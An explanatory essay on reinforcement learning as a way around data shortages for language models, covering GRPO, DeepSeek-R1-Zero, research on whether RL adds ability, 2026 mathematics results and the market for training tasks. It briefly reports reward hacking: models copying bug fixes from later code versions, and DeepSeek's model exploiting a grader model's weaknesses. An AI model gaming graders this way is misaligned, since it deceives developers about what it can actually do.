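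Anthropic also pays for data. In May 2025 it published a safety report, called a system card, with Claude Opus 4. The card lists as training data public web pages, private data from other companies, work by labelling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and data Anthropic generated itself. It gives no amounts.

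## Whether models can learn from graded tasks instead

Rewriting and repeating human text extend the supply by only a limited amount. Reinforcement learning, which Amodei listed in 2024 as one way to get past a shortage, needs only tasks and a way to score the results.

### From attempts to an update

The developer starts with a task whose result a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts the task many times. Its attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns. A grader then scores each attempt, in the simplest case giving 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

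The size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same task. A popular method called GRPO gives each attempt a weight, known as its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the whole group of scores. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts. The average score is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so each success gets a weight of about +5.6 and each failure only −0.18. Training strongly reinforces whatever the model did in the two successful attempts. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

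| Successes in 64 attempts | Average score | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | +5.6 | −0.18 |
| 32 | 0.50 | +1 | −1 |
| 62 | 0.97 | +0.18 | −5.6 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | none |

Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible for the model. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks. Several of them wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and an 87% chance in 64.

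In Go, the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to build a grader. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable, because a program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time however strong it gets. A language model has neither advantage, so people must find suitable tasks and build graders for them. Training on checkable tasks avoids the Skeptic's objection about judging new reasoning, because the grader checks only the answer. This works as long as bad reasoning seldom leads to right answers.

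### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI had already trained its o1 model on mathematics and coding problems in this way, but DeepSeek gave the first detailed public demonstration in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They showed it no worked solutions. They used a short template to prompt it to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and had it attempt each question 16 times. They checked the mathematics answers with simple rules and the code with test cases, and also gave the model credit for using the right format.

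Training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also wrote much longer solutions than before, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although the researchers had not directly rewarded any of this.

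The experiment needed very little human data beyond the pretraining data. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and went through the question set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The model wrote 5.3 million attempts at them. If a question and its answer take 200 tokens, people supplied about 40 million tokens for this stage, or roughly one for every 350,000 tokens of pretraining text.

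DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a poor general assistant, though. It mixed Chinese and English, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 83.3% for the finished DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek also trained on example conversations and human preferences. It also started with some knowledge of mathematics, because its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues thought this exposure had let the base model produce plausible solutions, so that reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

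### Does the training add ability?

If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has, its gains will end once the model uses those abilities reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as solved if any one of k attempts is right.

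The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version in 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with correct reasoning.

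Pass@k is a generous measure. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so the problem will probably count as within its ability under pass@256, even though someone who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. Yue and colleagues also limited their conclusion to "current" methods. They noted that reinforcement learning had produced new strategies in games such as Go, and suggested that larger-scale training or longer interaction with an environment might do the same for language models.

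The clearest reply uses puzzles that no model could have seen in pretraining. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, inventing a programming language for it and writing new puzzles. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and returned to all-or-nothing scoring after about 100 steps. For another 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

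This is hard to describe as bringing out an existing ability, although the model must have known something about programming. But it learned only one narrow family of puzzles, with help from a carefully designed score. In a separate set of programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

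Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied what the new ability consists of. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. Before this second stage of training, the model solved none of the hardest puzzles in 1,024 attempts, and afterwards it could solve such puzzles within 16. It had learned to merge rules, so that if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", it turned "bae" into "a" in one step. These merged steps became common only if the pretraining data had contained long runs of simplifications, which suggests that reinforcement learning builds new procedures from parts learned in pretraining.

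The result is weaker than the 1,024 attempts suggest. The puzzles counted as hard because solving them one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed. With a higher limit, the original model might have solved many of them that way.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that such limits also matter in released models. He compared 20 of them with the models they came from, on physics and mathematics problems. Under tight limits, most of the change came from how often a model finished before its tokens ran out. Under looser limits, the trained models mainly improved by more often solving problems that the originals could sometimes solve. Problems the originals had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. For 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, the result held up in just 3.5% of cases when Yang tested them again or read the solutions.

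*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* offers a way to reconcile these results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but did not help them solve any new problems within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, extended what they could solve, but training on much longer problems did not. The models could also carry a skill over to another setting if about 1% of the pretraining data covered that setting, but not if only 0.1% did.

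Other work supports the idea that the choice of problems matters. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracked individual problems and found that ordinary training made some unsolvable ones solvable, but losses on other problems hid the gain. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 worked solutions per round to problems near or beyond their limits, then trained them with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the originals did, though some of that gain must have come from the teacher who supplied the solutions.

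The objection therefore holds for much of the training that researchers can inspect, but not for reinforcement learning in general. These experiments used small models, and frontier labs train on far more tasks. Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while at 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that tasks cannot fully replace pretraining text, because a model needs some knowledge of a subject before it can succeed often enough to learn more.

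### Mathematics in 2026

Models have come far in mathematics, a field where computers can check the work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (*New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

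Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, roughly as the rules of Go determine who won a game, but someone still has to choose a theorem worth proving and state it correctly.

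These results are strong evidence against the Skeptic's estimate that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 1e35 FLOP. OpenAI has not said how much compute its model used, but even a hundred times the compute estimated for Grok 4 would be 5e28 FLOP, two million times less than the Skeptic's figure. Mathematics may be unusually easy to learn from graded tasks, so other sciences could need much more compute.

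The results do not show which kind of training was responsible. Will DePue (willdepue) attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics to custom tasks for reinforcement learning and to carefully collected text for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If he is right, people first had to gather a lot of specialised data.

### The market for tasks

Companies now do much of that gathering as a business. The tasks have spread from mathematics and code to office work, for which companies build RL environments, which are simulated programs or websites where a model can practise. In a copy of Excel, for example, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a correct table.

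Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a convincing copy of the messaging program Slack at about $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of it were spent on the environments themselves.

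Labs can afford to pay for these tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The people they interviewed thought the main bottleneck was keeping quality high while making more tasks. Builders have to manage many contractors and make sure the contractors aren't just using language models to do the work. Builders also have to stop the models being trained from cheating. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the same project, and rewarding it for this will train it to cheat again. A bad task can waste more money than it cost to make, since the task-building company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task.

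Tasks also become less useful as models get better at them, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once a model succeeds about 70% of the time. DePue thinks hard tasks are already running short. He puts spending on outside data at about $7 billion a year and expects it to pass $100 billion by 2030. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier labs, says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" (red teamers test systems by attacking them). He warns that rushing the work just produces "slop".

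The shortage is therefore now partly one of tasks, and of experts who can write them, rather than of text. This shortage is easier to manage because a lab can pay people to write more tasks, but it cannot buy another internet's worth of text. The new data still takes money and human work to produce, though the phrase "many ways to generate it" might have suggested otherwise in 2023.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

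DePue argues that a great deal of practical knowledge was never published and exists only inside organisations or in people's heads, so it may not be in any dataset. In his view, a more efficient learner would not solve this, because no method can learn from information that nobody has recorded. He thinks frontier models would be as good at accounting as at programming if developers had equally good data for it.

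Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the point to AI research. He told Transformer that the work depends on skills people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and making chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin. He expects their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays would add up to several years.

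Tom Davidson reaches a different conclusion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects AI systems to become good enough at AI research to invent a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. Developers could then collect enough examples of most jobs within a few months. He argues that a method developed on computer tasks should work elsewhere too, because the same learning method was used to master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. He accepts that progress will slow once models have learned what human experts can teach and have to produce better data themselves, but he does not expect it to stop.

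Davidson and Reed disagree less than this suggests. Davidson agrees that skills learned by reinforcement learning still transfer poorly, and that automating AI research may first require data on most parts of the job. Reed expects a delay rather than a permanent halt. They disagree mainly about how soon someone will find a much more efficient learning method. Nobody has one yet, so Davidson's timetable is more speculative than Reed's.

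Davidson also thinks the limited supply of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. He offers this as an illustration and measures neither effect, but it fits the rest of the evidence and supports the broader reading of Amodei's forecast better than the narrow one.

Amodei's remaining doubt in 2026 was about tasks whose results are hard to check. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran into this problem when they used another model to grade tasks such as writing. With longer training, the model being trained learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so they used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Programming has a milder version of the problem, because many programs pass the same tests and some are much better designed than others. Labs now often have a language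 model grade work against a written list of criteria, but such a grader can reward only qualities that someone has described and that it can recognise.
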